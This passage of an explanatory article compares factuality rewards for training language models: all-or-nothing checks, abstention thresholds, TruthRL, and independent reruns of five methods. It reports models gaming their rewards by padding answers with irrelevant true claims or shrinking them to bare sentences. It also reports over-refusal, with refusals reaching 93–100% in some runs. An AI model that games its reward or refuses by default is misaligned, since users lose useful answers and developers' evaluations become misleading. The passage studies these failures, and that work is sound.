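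### All or nothing

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages. The answer earns 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The biography of Ada Marsh shows how this changes the incentives.

| Answer | Precision | $F/(T+1)$ | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 67% | 0.57 | 0 |
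| With four more true remarks about plants | 80% | 0.73 | 0 |
| Without the wrong birth date | 80% | 0.67 | 1 |
| "Marsh was a botanist" and nothing else | 100% | 0.50 | 1 |

The middle score favours padding the answer over correcting it. A relevance bonus of 0.1 for the corrected answer would reverse that order, but an answer with eight extra remarks would earn 0.80 and again score higher. Padding gains nothing under the all-or-nothing reward, but a bare sentence earns as much as a full biography, so only the constraint that keeps the model close to its starting point preserves detail. When the researchers weakened that constraint, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers.

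They trained copies of Qwen3 8B with different rewards on the same kind of prompts.

| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | General quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, rated by a language model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore's claim-by-claim score | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

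This is close to the experiment needed to test the rater explanation, because it keeps the starting model the same and replaces an overall impression with a check. Long answers became slightly less accurate when the impression was rewarded and much more accurate when the check was. But the impression came from a language model, so the result is not direct evidence about human raters.

In one example, the quality judge scored an answer with a factual error just 0.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than the corrected version. This suggests that the judge can give errors too little weight even when it detects them. A rater who notices an error but cares more about thoroughness would produce the same weak training signal.

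With the all-or-nothing reward, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

### When answering pays

For short questions with known answers, the checker can compare the answer with the key without a search. Developers can set the reward for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

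$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Abstaining scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being correct, $p$, is greater than the threshold, $t$. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper misprints the 3-point penalty as 2.) A blind guess at Adam Kalai's birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, has an expected score of about −0.99 even at the 50% threshold.

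Only the relative sizes of the rewards affect whether the model should answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies all three rewards by $1-t$. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer then earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, but the model should still answer only when it is more than 85% sure.

More generally, if the reward is $r$ for a right answer, $w$ for a wrong one and $a$ for an abstention, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability $p$ of being right exceeds $(a-w)/(r-w)$. This threshold provides a way to compare rewards that look quite different. For KnowRL, another factuality method from 2026, the table shows only the part of the reward that grades the answer.

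| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answer if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |
| Kalai's rule with $t = 0.9$ | 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | Never |

Under the all-or-nothing reward, answering never scores higher than abstaining, so without something to limit abstention, training would not encourage a model to attempt questions it might get wrong.

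Wei, Yang and colleagues tested the three-way reward of 1, 0 and −1 in *TruthRL* (2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions and tested it on four, without access to documents. *TIAR* (2026) points out that these reward values fix the threshold at 50%.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Reward for right or wrong only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
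| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The reward that scored answers only as right or wrong counted abstention as an error, and the model stopped abstaining. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered accuracy by about one point. This supports the claim that scoring can cause guessing and can also largely stop it. The RLHF result is less informative, because RLHF made this model less accurate but improved it slightly when documents were available.

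Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on the set used in training, this time with documents. By the formula above, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. As the formula predicts, the model abstained more as the threshold rose. Abstentions increased from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7%, while wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. Right answers fell by one point at the first step and by six at the second, even though the second step prevented fewer wrong answers.

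### Stating the threshold in the question

A doctor may want a higher confidence threshold than someone settling a bet, so Kalai's team suggests stating the threshold in the question, which would let one model serve both.

Current open models mostly don't follow such instructions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold. Moon notes that four leading commercial models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they scored worse than a model that always abstains.

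Earlier attempts to train this skill had failed, and He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a likely reason. A common training algorithm samples several answers to one question, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half of the sampled answers are wrong and half abstain. Abstaining earns 0, while a wrong answer earns −1 at a threshold of 50% and −9 at a threshold of 90%. After the subtraction and division, wrong answers get −1 and abstentions get +1 at either threshold, so the model receives the same training signal.

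The researchers removed the division and gradually scaled down the largest penalties to keep training stable. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which a model with 4 billion parameters abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the target did control how cautiously the model answered, although 81% falls short of the 90% requested.

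### Rerunning five methods

Most of these results come from the teams that invented the methods. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five of the methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and FactGRPO (Amatya and colleagues' name for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues). They first repeated each method in its original setting as closely as the released code and data allowed.

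| Method | Published result | Rerun | Main difference in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 5.6 points better than ordinary training on biographies; preferred 51.2% of the time | 2.6 points better; preferred 37.7% of the time | Substitute reward models and a newer judge |
| FactAlign | +24.8 points on a combined score for precision and detail | −2.6 points | Left out general training data |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 1.9% to 4.6% | Rose from 2.0% to 5.7% | Tested the released model |
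| FactGRPO | Biography precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% | Rose from 35.8% to 36.9% | About a tenth of the training |
| FAITH | +1.2 points on average | +0.3 points | Reinforcement learning on about a tenth of the prompts |

None of the five experiments reproduced in full, but they failed in different ways. FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points, so the retrained version may have failed because of the missing data. KnowRL's published gain reproduced, but it means very little because the score ignored refusals, which rose from 10% to 93% of questions. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500 questions.

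The researchers then trained all five methods on Llama 3.1 8B and ran the same tests. On short questions, no method clearly improved on the untrained model, and two did much worse on TruthfulQA, where FAITH lost about 25 points and FactGRPO about 18. On long answers, only two gains were statistically significant, both on biographies after a filter for relevance. FAITH gained in precision because its biographies averaged three words, and FactGRPO's combined score rose by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

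Amatya's team trace the poor results to rewards for length, format or brevity:

- **Length:** FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of claims even when precision stays the same. At 50% precision, two claims earn 0.33 from its main term and twenty earn 0.48. True but irrelevant claims count in full. Asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, one version said it had no information on him, described what garden designers do, and scored 0.93 for factuality.
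- **Format:** KnowRL gives points for putting reasoning and answers inside set markers, and FactGRPO subtracts a point when they are missing. When the researchers scored every model's answers with every method's reward, FactGRPO's reward ranked its own model first only because the others failed this format check.
- **Brevity:** FAITH learned from short answers to quiz questions, and its reward model accepted any reply that the correct answer contained.

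About two fifths of the long answers contained true but irrelevant claims, whichever method produced them. Training may not have caused this, since the untrained model already averaged about 1.4 such claims per biography, slightly more than FactGRPO's 1.1. The study shows that the reward would favor padding, but not that the model learned to pad during its short training run. Better evidence of such learning comes from Chen and Kulikov's own experiment, in which GPT-4o rated the answers less favorably as their factual scores rose.

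The reruns also can't show whether FactGRPO works at full strength, because they used so little training and updated only a small add-on to the model. Each method had one training run on the common model. The study didn't include TruthRL or the all-or-nothing reward, which have some of the largest reported gains. It does show that a rising factuality score is weak evidence of a more truthful model unless the researchers also report relevance, the number of claims and the refusal rate.

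### What a check can miss

How well a check measures factuality depends on the evidence it uses. When Amatya's team replaced web search with each person's Wikipedia article, the measured precision of biographies fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web pages had supported.

Two of the researchers also judged 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they found support for 97% of the claims VeriScore had marked as supported, but also for about 35% of those it had marked as unsupported. Training on such ratings would discourage some true statements, particularly on subjects that little has been written about.

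The methods differ in how they treat claims that no source confirms or refutes. VeriScore counts the claim about Ada Marsh's diary as unsupported, a rule that also penalizes true but obscure facts. The all-or-nothing reward lets the claim through because no page contradicts it, which leaves room for plausible inventions. Chen, Asai and colleagues also discarded training prompts with fewer than three relevant web pages, so the model was not trained directly on the subjects where inventions are hardest to catch.

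True statements that mislead are even harder to catch. The camping shop's chatbot could say its tent stayed completely dry in a drizzle test, and the claim would pass every check described here. Splitting an answer into single claims may hide the problem, since the false impression comes from what the answer leaves out.

Allowing a model to abstain can also reduce the number of questions it gets right. After all-or-nothing training, Qwen3 8B correctly answered 20.6% of a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects when it had to answer, but only about 18% when it could decline. On a set of difficult science questions, the figures were 48.8% and about 44%. The model declined 27.5% of the science questions. Each had four options, so blind guessing on the declined questions would have added about seven points. Many of the lost right answers may therefore have been lucky guesses, which are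 of little use to someone who wants the truth.

A model trained this way may learn to abstain on almost every question. In four of Amatya's early KnowRL runs, refusals reached 97–100%. Once every sampled answer to a question is a refusal, all earn the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to learn from, so the model may keep refusing. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theory of such collapses and notes that several other teams ran into an "abstention trap".

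### A cheaper check for offence

Developers have had automatic checks for offensive text for much longer than for factual errors. A toxicity classifier such as Perspective scores text without a search or an answer key, so a developer can run it on training data, every sampled answer, and the output users see. Checking the facts in one long answer is slower because it involves dozens of claims and a search for each. Some newer methods avoid searching during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, prepares a checklist of facts in advance and uses a reward model trained to judge truthfulness.

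This difference in trade-offs could make offence easier to remove even if raters noticed both faults equally often. The effect on other test scores adds a further advantage. Kalai and colleagues point out that a single test can deal with a model that starts too many answers with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't affect its other scores, whereas a model that stops guessing loses points on most of the tests that developers care about. Insults seem closer to "Certainly", since a model that stops insulting people is no worse at mathematics.

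A quick classifier for offensiveness can't explain the whole difference. InstructGPT's reward came only from people's rankings, so any difference that arose at that stage had another cause. The classifier's speed also isn't a wholly separate explanation, because it depends partly on offence following patterns that a program can learn from wording, while a birthday has to be looked up. The main results of the factuality experiments don't include offensiveness, so they can't show whether an equally quick and accurate check would reduce falsehoods as much as offensiveness.

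Part of the apparent difference may also come from using the same kind of tool for training and measurement. If a developer trains a model to lower its Perspective score and then reports that score, the model will look less offensive even if it still makes the offensive remarks that Perspective misses. The same problem arises when a developer uses VeriScore both to train a model and to test its factuality.
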